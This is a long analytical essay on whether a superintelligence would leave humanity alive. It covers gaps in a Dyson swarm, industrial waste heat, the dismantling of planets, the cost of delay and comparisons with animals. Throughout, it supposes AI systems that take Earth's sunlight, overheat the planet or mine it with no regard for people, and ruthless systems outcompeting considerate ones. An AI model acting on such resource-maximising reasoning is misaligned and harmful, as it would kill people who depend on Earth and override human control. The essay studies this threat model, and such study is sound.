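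A more realistic estimate of the power people would need without a biosphere includes artificial light, heat, air and water. At 10 kilowatts per person, roughly what an average American uses today for all purposes, 8 billion people would need 80 terawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output (original calculation). Lighting the whole Earth takes about 2,000 times as much. So if a superintelligence cared only about keeping people alive, and wanted to use as little power as possible, it might move everyone into sealed habitats and take the rest of the light. Those people would count as surviving non-participants, but most of them would probably not feel that the Earth had been spared.

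### Why the gap has to be larger than the Earth's share

To keep the Earth fully lit, a swarm would have to leave out more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its collectors. A gap of that size, always facing the Earth, would be enough if the Sun were a single point of light. But the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and every place on the Earth's daytime side receives light from the whole solar disc. If the gap were too small, people on the Earth would see only part of the Sun through it, as in a partial eclipse.

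To find the right size, imagine straight lines running from the edge of the Sun to the edge of the Earth. Together they enclose all the light that travels from one to the other. The bundle is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as the Earth at the other, and it narrows evenly in between. At a distance r from the Sun, its radius is

h = R_sun(1 − r/d) + R_earth(r/d)

A swarm at that distance needs a round gap of radius h. The fraction of the light that goes through it is the area of the gap divided by the area of the sphere, πh²/(4πr²), or h²/(4r²).

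This gap has to follow the Earth around its orbit. Instead of moving it, a builder could leave a permanent band open around the middle of the sphere, wide enough that the whole Sun is visible from the Earth every day of the year. If the sphere has radius r and the band has width 2h, the band's area is 4πrh, so it lets out a share h/r of the light.

The table gives original calculations from these two formulas, with 696,000 km for the Sun's radius and a circular orbit for the Earth.

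| Distance of the swarm from the Sun | Share of the Sun's light lost through a moving gap | Share lost through a permanent band |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the Earth's distance | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 percent |
| Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 percent |
| Half the Earth's distance | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.47 percent |
| Nine tenths of the Earth's distance | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.056 percent |
| Just inside the Earth's orbit | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0043 percent |

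Yudkowsky's figure appears only in the last row, where the lines have narrowed to about the width of the Earth and the width of the Sun no longer matters. At Mercury's distance, the moving gap would be about 860,000 km across, more than twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and would let out about 30,000 times as much light as the Earth receives. A gap there that let out only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light would be about 4,900 km across, and daylight on the Earth would be about 1/30,000 of its normal strength. This would be perhaps a dozen times brighter than a full moon, but far too dim for crops.

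*Welfare biology and AI* treats the Sun as a point. For a swarm at Mercury's distance, it puts the moving gap at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere and the permanent band at about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Accounting for the Sun's actual size makes the gap about 27,000 times larger and the band about 185 times larger. A moving gap would still take only 14 millionths of the light. But the permanent band would take 0.74 percent, which is no longer trivial, since it is about 150 billion times the power humanity uses today. Leaving a hole can therefore mean giving up anywhere from less than a billionth of the swarm's energy to several percent, depending on where the swarm is and how much effort the builder makes.

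### How to make it cheaper

A moving gap is hard to keep open because collectors closer to the Sun travel faster than the Earth does. At Mercury's distance they orbit the Sun in 88 days, while the gap must take a year. So the same collectors can't stay around the gap unless something other than gravity controls their motion. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* mentions this difficulty in a note and concludes that such gaps are physically possible but would not be easy to set up.

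*Welfare biology and AI* suggests fitting the collectors with thrusters so they can move aside. It would be simpler for each collector to turn edge-on to the Sun as it passes in front of the Earth, since a thin sheet casts almost no shadow from that angle. At Mercury's distance, a collector crossing the middle of the gap at right angles to the Earth's orbit would have to stay edge-on for about five hours. Few collectors are in the gap at any time, so the average collector would lose only about seven minutes of sunlight a year (original calculations). The main expense would be the sensors, motors and control system that turn them all at the right moment.

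Collectors in free orbits can't maintain the permanent band, which the essay describes as a way to ensure that no collector's orbit ever crosses the line between the Sun and the Earth. Every free orbit around the Sun lies in a plane that passes through the Sun's center, and any such plane cuts the plane of the Earth's orbit. A collector on a tilted orbit must therefore cross the band twice each time around, and one whose orbit isn't tilted stays in the band permanently. To keep the band empty, the builder would have to hold the collectors up by some other force, such as the pressure of sunlight on very light sheets. Otherwise the collectors would have to turn edge-on at every crossing. The band would then need timing too and lose its apparent advantage in robustness, so the builder might as well make a moving gap, which wastes much less light.

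Even with a moving gap at Mercury's distance, only about 1/30,000 of the light let through would reach the Earth. More collectors farther out could catch most of the rest, as long as they stayed out of the narrowing cone of light that reaches the Earth. With enough of them, the loss would fall back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the fraction that the Earth itself absorbs or reflects.

Mirrors could also keep the Earth lit. The forum post *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* asks what would happen to the Earth if an AI were nice enough to leave it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into a Dyson sphere. One answer it considers is that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to the Earth using few resources. This seems right, but ordinary flat mirrors would work poorly. Light reflected from one at Mercury's distance from the Sun would spread to about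 2.2 million km across before it reached the Earth, which is less than 13,000 km wide. A relay of mirrors or lenses could reduce the spreading by widening the beam first, like a telescope used backwards. In principle, nearly all of the light could then reach the Earth, although the last mirror or lens would have to be very large.

The superintelligence could also light the Earth with lamps. At a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth, in the direction of the Sun, an object can keep pace with the Earth. A panel of lamps there, slightly wider than the Earth, would look about the same size as the Sun from the ground, and days and seasons would carry on as before. If the swarm turned a third of the sunlight it caught into electricity, and the lamps turned half of that into light aimed at the Earth, this would use about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output (original calculation). That is six times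 the sunlight the Earth naturally receives, but about 5,000 times less than goes through a moving gap at Mercury's distance.

Artificial light might eventually be the only option. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that machines will have largely consumed the Sun itself within 10,000 years, because whoever has more machines and computers has a competitive advantage. A gap would then let through little or no sunlight. The power to light the Earth would have to come from whatever had replaced the Sun, and would presumably still be a tiny part of the total.

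### Waste heat

A swarm of solar collectors would affect the Earth's temperature as well as its light. Unless the swarm stored the energy it captured or beamed it elsewhere, it would give off nearly all of it as infrared radiation. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit that radiated evenly in all directions would send the Earth about as much power as the Sun does now, but in a form that plants can't use. The Earth might then stay warm in permanent darkness. According to *Welfare biology and AI*, the surface would freeze within months and the oceans would follow over centuries, which could happen if the waste heat went somewhere else. Crops would fail in either case.

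The heat matters even more if the builder does leave a gap, since the Earth would then receive a similar amount of infrared in addition to its ordinary sunlight. Doubling the incoming power raises a planet's absolute temperature by about 19 percent. By this report's own rough estimate, that would raise the Earth's average temperature from about 15°C to nearly 70°C. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* also warns that the infrared would "cook Earth" unless the builder aimed it carefully. The builder could do this by keeping flat radiators edge-on to the Earth, because they emit almost nothing in that direction. This need not use much energy, but it would add a constraint to the design of every collector.

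A swarm built beyond the Earth's orbit would not need a gap, because nothing would come between the Earth and the Sun. A builder might prefer such a swarm anyway, because solar cells work badly when they are hot and a larger sphere would be cooler. A complete sphere at the Earth's distance would be at about 400 kelvin (127°C), according to *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015). It would be hotter than the Earth because the Earth gives off heat from four times the area on which it intercepts sunlight, while for the sphere the two areas are equal. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) concluded that only a sphere extending beyond the Earth's orbit could allow life on Earth to persist while keeping the cells cool enough.

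But the sphere would then enclose the Earth, and its inner surface would heat the planet. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a large sphere of this kind would warm the Earth by 140°C. As a compromise, Peters proposed a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of a full sphere and need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

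This is the best case for people who hope to survive by being overlooked. A superintelligence that wanted cool solar cells, and ran short of silicon at about the right moment, might leave the Earth lit and only slightly warmer without giving humans any thought. But if it found more material and kept building, the warming would continue towards the figure for the complete sphere. A distant swarm also needs much more material. Catching a given amount of light at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun takes 30 times the collecting area needed at Mercury's distance, so a builder in a hurry has a reason to start close to the Sun.

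### Keeping the Earth lit

Any swarm needs constant steering to keep its collectors from colliding. Lacki calculated that a full swarm on randomly arranged orbits at the Earth's distance would destroy itself within about a year if its guidance failed. Each collision would throw out fragments fast enough to break other collectors, and this chain of collisions could grind the swarm down within days of starting. A builder who wanted the swarm to last would therefore already be tracking and steering its collectors, and instructing them to turn edge-on when they pass between the Sun and the Earth would be a small change.

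The builder could just as easily leave the instruction out or drop it later. Collision avoidance keeps the swarm working, so the builder has good reason to maintain it, but the gap does nothing for the swarm. If the collectors at Mercury's distance stopped turning edge-on, those already on their way would fill the gap within about five hours. *Welfare biology and AI* points out that even a swarm designed to spare the Earth could also darken it gradually, if broken collectors drifted in front of it and nobody replaced them.

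Keeping the Earth lit would therefore take very little of the Sun's output, which helps defenders of the Singularity. With good engineering, a superintelligence could do it with a few billionths or less, and even a fairly crude moving gap would take only some millionths. But a builder that wants all the light would still have a use for the Earth's share, so defenders can't assume it would be indifferent to losing it. With a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit, somebody would have to plan for the gap, aim the waste heat elsewhere and keep both arrangements working for as long as people live here. Neglect alone would be enough to kill them, so their survival would depend on whether the superintelligence had any reason to give up even this little light and maintain those arrangements.

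## The Earth's matter and heat: why nearby resources matter most

People who doubt that a superintelligence would bother with the Earth usually point to how much matter there is elsewhere. The Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the solar system's planets and 3 millionths of the mass of the Sun. All the human bodies on it weigh about 400 million metric tons, less than one ten-trillionth of the planet's mass, so a superintelligence short of atoms would be unlikely to start with people. In 1998 Sandberg left open whether the Powers would have to struggle for resources in the solar system. Given these figures, it seems they would not.

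But the figures don't account for some kilograms being harder to get than others. To take a planet apart, a builder has to lift all its matter away against the planet's gravity. The energy needed is called the gravitational binding energy. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, it is 3GM²/(5R), where G is the gravitational constant, so the average kilogram takes 3GM/(5R). The table gives original calculations from this formula.

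| Planet | Share of planetary mass | Energy to lift away an average kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.012 percent | 5 megajoules |
| Mars | 0.024 percent | 8 megajoules |
| Venus | 0.18 percent | 32 megajoules |
| Earth | 0.22 percent | 38 megajoules |
| Uranus | 3.3 percent | 140 megajoules |
| Neptune | 3.8 percent | 170 megajoules |
| Saturn | 21 percent | 390 megajoules |
| Jupiter | 71 percent | 1,100 megajoules |

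The four giant planets hold more than 99 percent of the planets' mass, but removing a kilogram from one of them takes about 4 to 29 times as much energy as removing it from the Earth. Jupiter and Saturn are also mostly hydrogen and helium. A builder that wanted rock and metal would look first at the four inner planets, and the Earth makes up half of their mass. The asteroids are even easier to mine because they have almost no gravity, but the whole asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass. The Earth would therefore come late in a sensible order of mining, but well before most of the solar system.

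### Where the machines start

At the beginning of a takeoff, even this order would matter less than where the machines already are. The power stations, chip factories, mines and ports are all on the Earth. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while all satellites together generate less than a gigawatt. So although the Earth has only 0.2 percent of the mass of the solar system's planets, it would have over 99.99 percent of the power a new superintelligence could get.

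*If Anyone Builds It*'s online essay *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* argues that nearby resources matter most. This is its first answer to people who point to the size of the solar system. An AI will start out on the Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn matter into probes. Leaving the planet alone would slow it down. Similarly, people mine iron ore in Australia, although the asteroids contain plenty of metal, because Australia is much easier to reach.

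Defenders can reply that space is out of reach for us because we need air and food, but that machines could leave much sooner. The question is then how much the machines would do on the Earth before leaving, and whether people could survive it.

### Industry that overheats the planet

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power a planet radiates is

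P = 4πR²σT⁴

where R is its radius, T its temperature in kelvin and σ a constant of nature. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Setting P to that value gives 255 K (−18°C), called the Earth's effective temperature. The ground is warmer, at about 288 K (15°C), because greenhouse gases hold back some of the heat.

If industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much power. Its effective temperature would rise by a factor of 2 to the power 1/4, or about 1.19, from 255 K to about 303 K. If the ground warmed by the same factor, its average temperature would approach 70°C, as it would if a Dyson swarm radiated its waste heat toward the Earth.

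Today's energy use would have to grow 6,000-fold to reach that level, which takes between 12 and 13 doublings. That would happen in 2039 if energy use doubled every year from late 2026, or around 2340 if it doubled every 25 years, about 2.8 percent growth a year. The damage starts well before that level, as these original calculations show.

| Doublings from today | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming at the surface | Date, doubling every year | Date, doubling every 25 years |
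|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 percent | 0.4°C | 2031 | 2151 |
| 8 | 4 percent | 3°C | 2034 | 2226 |
| 10 | 17 percent | 12°C | 2036 | 2276 |
| 12 | 68 percent | 40°C | 2038 | 2326 |
| 12.55 | 100 percent | 54°C | 2039 | 2340 |

The table assumes that the planet has had time to warm up fully. The oceans would delay the warming, but probably only by years, because at the rate in the last row, the heat released in a single year could warm the top 100 meters of the sea by about 25°C. The table also leaves out the extra water vapor in a hotter atmosphere, which would add to the warming. The warming becomes a problem only after many doublings. After five, industry would be 32 times its present size and the warming would be hard to notice, but five more would make the planet 12°C hotter.

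Other estimates agree fairly well. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) works out how growing energy use would heat an Earth-like planet, harming its biosphere and eventually depriving it of liquid water. It finds that the planet would become uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 percent a year. At that rate energy use doubles about every 70 years, so 12.55 doublings would take around 875 years. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) estimates that growth will reach its thermodynamic limit in less than 400 years, but that if a superintelligence sets off an economic explosion, it will do so only 26 to 30 years after the superintelligence is invented.

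*The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with present physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, robots that build more robots could double their number in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. About 5 million industrial robots at perhaps 5 kilowatts each would account for only one part in 800 of the world's present energy use, so their first nine or ten doublings would add almost no heat. If we start from the robots' energy use instead of the world's, matching the sunlight would take about 22 yearly doublings, which moves the date from 2039 to about 2049.

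The machines would also need the right kind of power. Burning all the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would supply 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts for only about four days. Fusion using the deuterium in the oceans could supply that much for roughly four million years, and power beamed down from space could also supply it. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than either, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway.

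A superintelligence without fusion might never overheat the planet, but it would want land for solar panels. Panels with 20 percent efficiency covering every continent would supply about 280 times today's energy use, a level that demand would reach after just over eight doublings. Farms and pastures take up about a third of the land, and people would starve long before the panels covered all of it.

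Nobody in either case wants human atoms or wants people dead. The deaths would be purely a side effect, since the heat that kills people is something the machines are trying to get rid of. An operator that cared only about its equipment might let the Earth become far too hot for people before the heat became a serious problem for its machines. Many computer chips work at 80°C, whereas people can't survive for long once the wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) reaches about 35°C. One more doubling after the last row of the table would bring the average surface temperature above the boiling point of water, and by then most of the operator's machines would have trouble working too.

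It would be easy to set a limit on heat from industry that people could live with. If industry on the Earth released no more than 1 percent as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, it would warm the planet by at most about 0.7°C. That would still allow about 60 times today's energy use, and any further growth would have to happen in space. But a superintelligence would reach this limit in about six years if its energy use doubled every year. By then it would need somewhere else to expand, or it would have to be willing to wait.

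### Taking planets apart

The best-known plan for expanding beyond the Earth is also the plan that darkens it in the calculations about sunlight. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wanted to show how easily a civilization could spread to other galaxies. They used what they call exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build, and they chose Mercury as the material for a Dyson swarm.

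The machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels. The system turns a third of the sunlight it catches into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy goes into launching material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material can be made into collectors, and processing it and putting it in orbit takes five years. Under these assumptions, each square kilometer of panels launches enough material in five years to make nearly 700 more (original calculation). About six such rounds would use up the planet, hence the figure of 31 years.

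Mercury's binding energy is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or about 80 minutes of the Sun's output. The Earth's is about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or about a week of the Sun's output. These comparisons leave out the heat that dismantling a planet would produce, so they make the job sound smaller than it would be, even for someone with a complete Dyson swarm.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticizes the design for taking Mercury apart, and heat is an obvious objection. If a tenth of the energy used in the project's last and busiest four years turned into heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 7,600 K to radiate it away, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling the core, and a builder could do much of the refining in orbit with large radiators, but 31 years still looks too short to disassemble the whole planet.

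A swarm may not need a whole planet, though. They think the collectors would most likely be films about a thousandth of a millimeter thick, supported by stiffer struts. The film for a complete sphere at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3 × 10²⁰ kg, which is a thousandth of Mercury's mass and about a seventh of the asteroid belt's. If the struts and machinery weighed no more than a few times as much as the film, the asteroids could supply all the material. Even the heavier version of the swarm would take less than 0.1 percent of the planets' total mass.

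This is good news for defenders, because it means a superintelligence could capture nearly all of the Sun's energy without using any of the Earth's matter. It would have a use for the Earth only if it wanted matter for something other than capturing energy, such as building more computers, and had already used up the rock that was easier to obtain or was working on several planets at once.

If the builder did take the Earth apart, people would die near the start. Suppose it is so efficient that only 1 percent of the energy used to lift material off the planet ends up as heat there. To keep that heat below what the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the builder would have to spread the work over almost 600,000 years, and even then the surface would be at nearly 70°C. There is no practical way to mine the whole planet while people go on living there. A builder that wanted to keep them alive would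 do better to move them. Sealed habitats weighing 1,000 metric tons per person would take about a billionth of the Earth's mass for 8 billion people, though many would no doubt refuse to go.

### Leave early, or use the Earth first?

Machines would have several reasons to leave the Earth early. A square meter of panel in orbit near the Earth receives about seven times as much sunlight as an average square meter of ground, because night, clouds and air don't reduce the light. At Mercury's distance, it would receive nearly seven times as much as it does near the Earth. Space also has no rain or rust, and low gravity makes heavy loads easier to move. Leaving takes fairly little energy, at 63 megajoules to lift a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity. A collector of the heavier kind in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, at about 4 kg per square meter, would collect enough energy to lift its own weight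 out in about six days. If rockets wasted nine tenths of their fuel's energy, it would take two months.

The Earth has advantages besides its factories. Running water and volcanic heat have concentrated many metals into rich ores, which are rarer on bodies that lack these processes. Air and water cool machines very well, while a machine in a vacuum has to radiate all its heat. Distance also matters more to faster minds. A signal takes between 5 and 12 minutes to reach Mercury. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, as in Vinge's thought experiment, even the shorter wait would feel like nearly ten years. Such a mind might want most of its computers close together, and the first ones will be on Earth.

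A superintelligence could send a small party to Mercury and keep building on Earth, though the two sides often argue as if it had to choose. Its good reasons to go into space early therefore do not show that it would leave the Earth alone. Those who believe it would leave the Earth alone need a reason to think that it would gain very little by staying.

Armstrong and Sandberg's figures suggest that this may be so. Their collectors multiply almost 700-fold every five years, so starting with 700 square kilometers of panels instead of one would finish the project only about five years sooner. Those panels would weigh nearly 3 million metric tons, but people have already installed far more than that. Lifting them off the Earth with rockets that waste nine tenths of their energy would take about one day of the world's present energy use (original calculations, which leave out the braking needed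 to land on Mercury). Saving another five years would require 700 times as many panels, and launching them would take about two years of today's energy use, which only a much larger industry on the Earth could spare.

A superintelligence could therefore get most of the benefit of the Earth's industry without making the planet uninhabitable. Using up the planet might save another five or ten years. Heat could slow the work on Mercury, but a larger first shipment wouldn't help much, because the work would reach the same heat limit sooner.

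Even five or ten years might be decisive if several superintelligences were racing one another. *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay about what happens when technology removes the limits that have shaped us, suggests that AIs free of any duty to respect human life and property may beat those that want to protect people, and then recycle human settlements as raw materials. At 700-fold growth every five years, a one-year lead would make one superintelligence almost four times as large as its rival, so a considerate superintelligence that held back on the Earth could lose everything to a ruthless one. The same worry about competition made Leitl so pessimistic on the Extropians list. This worry applies only if the rivals are close together and cannot agree on rules, and much less to a superintelligence that has the solar system to itself.

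### What a year's delay costs

A superintelligence without rivals might still be in a hurry, because the universe is expanding. Every year, some distant galaxies move too far away for anything sent from here to ever reach them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of a signal traveling at the speed of light. About three of them move out of reach each year, and the reachable volume shrinks by one part in 5 billion. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 percent of it out of reach, and it would take a billion years to lose a fifth. The proportions hardly change for spacecraft at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light.

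If sparing the Earth delayed a superintelligence by ten years, it would lose about 30 galaxies, or 2 billionths of what it could have reached. That is a tiny fraction but a large amount of matter. By Ord's figures, it would lose thousands of stars for each second of delay, and a single star like the Sun has as much mass as 333,000 Earths. A superintelligence that only wanted as much matter as possible would therefore use up the whole Earth to launch its probes one second sooner. It would also not wait even one second to mine the Earth first, since it could leave machines behind to do that after the probes had gone.

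An AI would need only a trivial amount of the Earth's matter to make its probes. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send two fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within reach at 80 percent of the speed of light. The fleet would weigh about 4 trillionths as much as the Earth, but launching it would use the full power of a Dyson swarm for six hours. An Earth-based industry large enough to double the planet's heat would need about 700,000 years to supply the same energy. A superintelligence that wanted to reach other galaxies would be short of energy, so it would want the swarm.

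*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that the fraction of the reachable universe lost each year is too small to justify "a grand strategy of haste". A year of extra preparation would be worth the delay if it raised the chance of success, or the speed of the spacecraft, by even one part in 5 billion. A superintelligence could probably find many ways to achieve that, such as testing its designs or checking that its copies would stay loyal. But this argument for launching later gives it no reason to spare anybody, because it could spend ten years testing probes in laboratories on the Earth and still overheat the planet.

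The calculation also depends on what the superintelligence wants. If its project fits inside the solar system, it loses nothing when a galaxy moves out of reach, although Armstrong and Sandberg point out that it might still send probes everywhere to stop others from taking resources they could use against it. The figures could also change, since Ord assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on the standard cosmological model.

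If we take the estimate at face value, a ten-year delay would lose a superintelligence 2 billionths of everything within its reach, which is close to the share of the Sun's output needed to light the Earth with lamps. It would accept the delay if it valued our survival at more than that, but if it gave no weight to human lives, it would have no reason to accept even so small a loss.

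## Ants, sparrows and cows: what comparisons with animals show

Humans place almost no value on the lives of individual ants, yet ants are thriving. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) conservatively estimates that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each person. They contain more carbon than all wild birds and mammals combined, and a fifth as much as humanity. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) puts the dry mass of all insects, mites, spiders and similar animals on land at about 300 million metric tons, though it could be anywhere from 100 to 500 million. The central estimate is similar to the mass of humanity and its livestock.

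Defenders of the Singularity often have ants in mind when they say that a superintelligence would leave us alone, whether or not it was kind. More capable species have been appearing for hundreds of millions of years, and simpler ones are still here. Animals did not replace bacteria, and humans have not replaced ants. If a weaker species usually survives next to a far stronger one that ignores it, then the elimination of humans would be an exception, and anyone who predicts it would have to explain why.

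### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

The fullest version of this reply is an essay by Kiel Brennan-Marquez on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. He was answering a well-known story, *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014), in which a flock decides that life would be easier with an owl to help build nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning how to tame owls first. The elder replies that taming sounds very difficult, so they should begin by finding an owl egg. The flock flies off to look for one, and the story ends with the few birds who stay behind discovering that it is hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practice on.

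Brennan-Marquez accepts that humans might turn out to be the sparrows. But he objects that sparrows and owls are only one pair of species, and that many other pairs get along better. He argues that when agents with conflicting goals each have some power, they tend to settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference.

In mutualism, both sides gain. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and catch more rodents near the monkeys. Mutualism can survive a huge difference in power, as it has between bees and humans. If bees in 10,000 BC had written papers warning about humans, they would have been right that there was some risk, but Brennan-Marquez thinks they would have given it too much weight, because humans came to need them as pollinators. A superintelligence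 that wanted rare orchids might likewise pay people to find them instead of building many robots to do it. It might also keep people in case they became useful later, much as humans keep domestic animals.

People and jellyfish normally avoid conflict. Each can hurt the other, but swimming somewhere else is easier than waging war on jellyfish. Brennan-Marquez adds that destroying an enemy gets harder as it goes on, because desperate survivors retaliate and sabotage. Gangs and companies therefore usually look for new markets or divide up the old ones instead of fighting to the end.

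He considers indifference the most common relationship, and perhaps the most likely one between humans and a superintelligence. People pay no attention to most plankton, and a superintelligence that wanted to master Go might pay no more attention to us. But one that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would probably kill everybody.

A superintelligence would be far more powerful than any animal, but Brennan-Marquez argues that extra ability, by itself, gives no reason to expect more catastrophes than the animal world has had. He reasons that greater ability makes avoidance and cooperation easier, as well as killing. If humans invented a weapon that could kill a whole school of jellyfish at once, the same technology might let a diver deal with the one jellyfish in the way, and few people would bother with the rest.

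This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that power leads automatically to killing. It also shows a weakness in the owl fable. Owls eat sparrows, so the owl is dangerous to them from the start, whereas killing as a side effect requires no interest in the victims. But the fable is better than the bee comparison in one way, because the sparrows can choose when to raise an owl and how well to prepare, as people who build a superintelligence can. Bees had no say in the arrival of humans.

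The essay is weakest where it relies on how common each relationship is. Brennan-Marquez points out that humans avoid or ignore far more ocean species than all the mammal species they have ever met. But most of those ocean species live in places that people can't farm or build on. He concedes that human indifference has had much worse results for many rainforest plants and animals. Their fate differs from that of plankton because people want the land under the rainforest. We can't tell by counting species whether non-participants would be more like the plankton or the rainforest animals. That depends on how much of what they live on the superintelligence would use.

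### When two species need the same things

Ecologists call the set of resources and conditions that a species depends on its niche. The more two niches overlap, the more each species reduces the number of the other that can live in the same place. The standard way to calculate the result is the Lotka-Volterra competition model, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. Applied to non-participants (H) and a superintelligence's machines (S), it says that the human population changes at the rate

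dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aS)/K_h)

Here r is how fast the human population grows when resources are plentiful, and K_h is the number of people the environment could support without machines. The number a is the harm one unit of machinery does to the human population, compared with the crowding one more person would cause. If a is 1, each new unit takes the place of one person, and if a is 0, machines and people don't compete.

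The machines follow a similar equation, with a limit of their own, K_s. If humans hardly get in their way, they grow until they reach K_s. The human population then stops changing when H equals K_h − aK_s. If that number is negative, it falls to zero. So non-participants persist if

K_h > aK_s

Suppose that K_h is 10 billion and K_s is 1,000 billion. If a is 0.001, the machines do as much harm as one billion extra people would, and about 9 billion people survive. If a is 0.02, they do as much harm as 20 billion extra people, which is more than the environment can support, so nobody survives. Yet an a of 0.02 means that it takes 50 machines to displace one person, which most people would probably call very mild competition.

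The deaths need not come quickly. If r is 2 percent a year and the machines are already at their limit, the second case would halve a population of 8 billion in about 22 years and reduce it to a million in about 420 (original calculations). Much of the decline could come from people having too few children to replace themselves, though a real famine would reduce the population much faster.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the machines multiply. The table keeps K_h at 10 and raises K_s.

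| K_s | People survive only if a is below | Nine tenths survive if a is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹² |

If K_s grows without limit, a has to fall towards zero. Stated exactly, resource indifference means that each unit of resources the superintelligence uses must take almost nothing from people, and the permitted amount shrinks as the superintelligence grows. The same calculation works with energy in place of numbers. The Sun's output is about 20 trillion times what humanity uses today. If a superintelligence used all of it, each watt it used would have to reduce the energy available to people by less than one 20-trillionth of a watt for them to have any left.

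The model also shows that greater ability does make a difference. Ability raises K_s, because a more capable superintelligence can find and use more energy and matter. It could also lower a, the harm done per unit, for instance by letting the machines move into space. Survival depends on the product of the two, so a superintelligence that grew a million-fold would have to do a million times less harm per unit just to leave people no worse off. This is possible, since a swarm of solar collectors can take none of the Earth's sunlight, however large it gets, but only if its builder leaves a proper gap in it.

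Some defenders expect this to happen without anyone arranging it. Ants need organic matter and humans need fuel and electricity, so a superintelligence might need something else that people have no use for. That is possible, but nobody has said what it would need, and people also depend on the obvious sources of energy, from today's power stations to the Sun.

The model treats *a* as fixed, but waste heat from industry on Earth would do almost no harm for the first few doublings and then make the planet unlivable within a few more. The model also leaves out intentions, so it can't represent machines that fear people, bargain with them or set up nature reserves. It can represent mutualism if *a* is negative, so that each additional unit of the stronger species raises the number of the weaker one. Honeybees and cattle have roughly followed this pattern, but the model can't predict how long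 such an arrangement will last.

### What humans have done to other mammals

Wild mammals are a better test than ants, because they need many of the same things as people, including space, fresh water and plants or prey. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million metric tons in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domestic mammals combined. Humans and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tons, and wild mammals' total weight has fallen by more than half. The Weizmann Institute's *Protecting Our Planet* puts the fall at about 70 percent, to 60 million tons.

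*The global biomass of wild mammals* breaks down a recent total, and Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* gives the figures for cattle and dogs.

| Group | Weight in millions of metric tons |
|---|---|
| All livestock | 630 |
| Cattle alone | 420 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Dogs | 21 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |

Estimates of the total weight of wild mammals are uncertain by a factor of about two, but even the highest estimate for wild land mammals, 38 million tons, is less than a tenth of the weight of all humans. Pet dogs and strays weigh about as much as all the wild deer, boar, elephants and other land mammals combined.

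If we assume the fall to 60 million tons and draw a straight line from the 1850s to today, wild mammals lost about 0.16 tons for each ton that people and livestock gained. On that line, wild mammals would disappear once humans and livestock reached about 1,500 million tons, a third more than now (original calculations). It would be a mistake to use this as a forecast, because marine mammals account for about two thirds of the loss, and people killed whales mostly by hunting them, not by using up their food. The total weight of marine mammals has also risen moderately in recent decades, while humans and livestock kept growing. Most countries had agreed to stop commercial whaling by then, so restraint by the stronger species made a difference that the competition model cannot represent.

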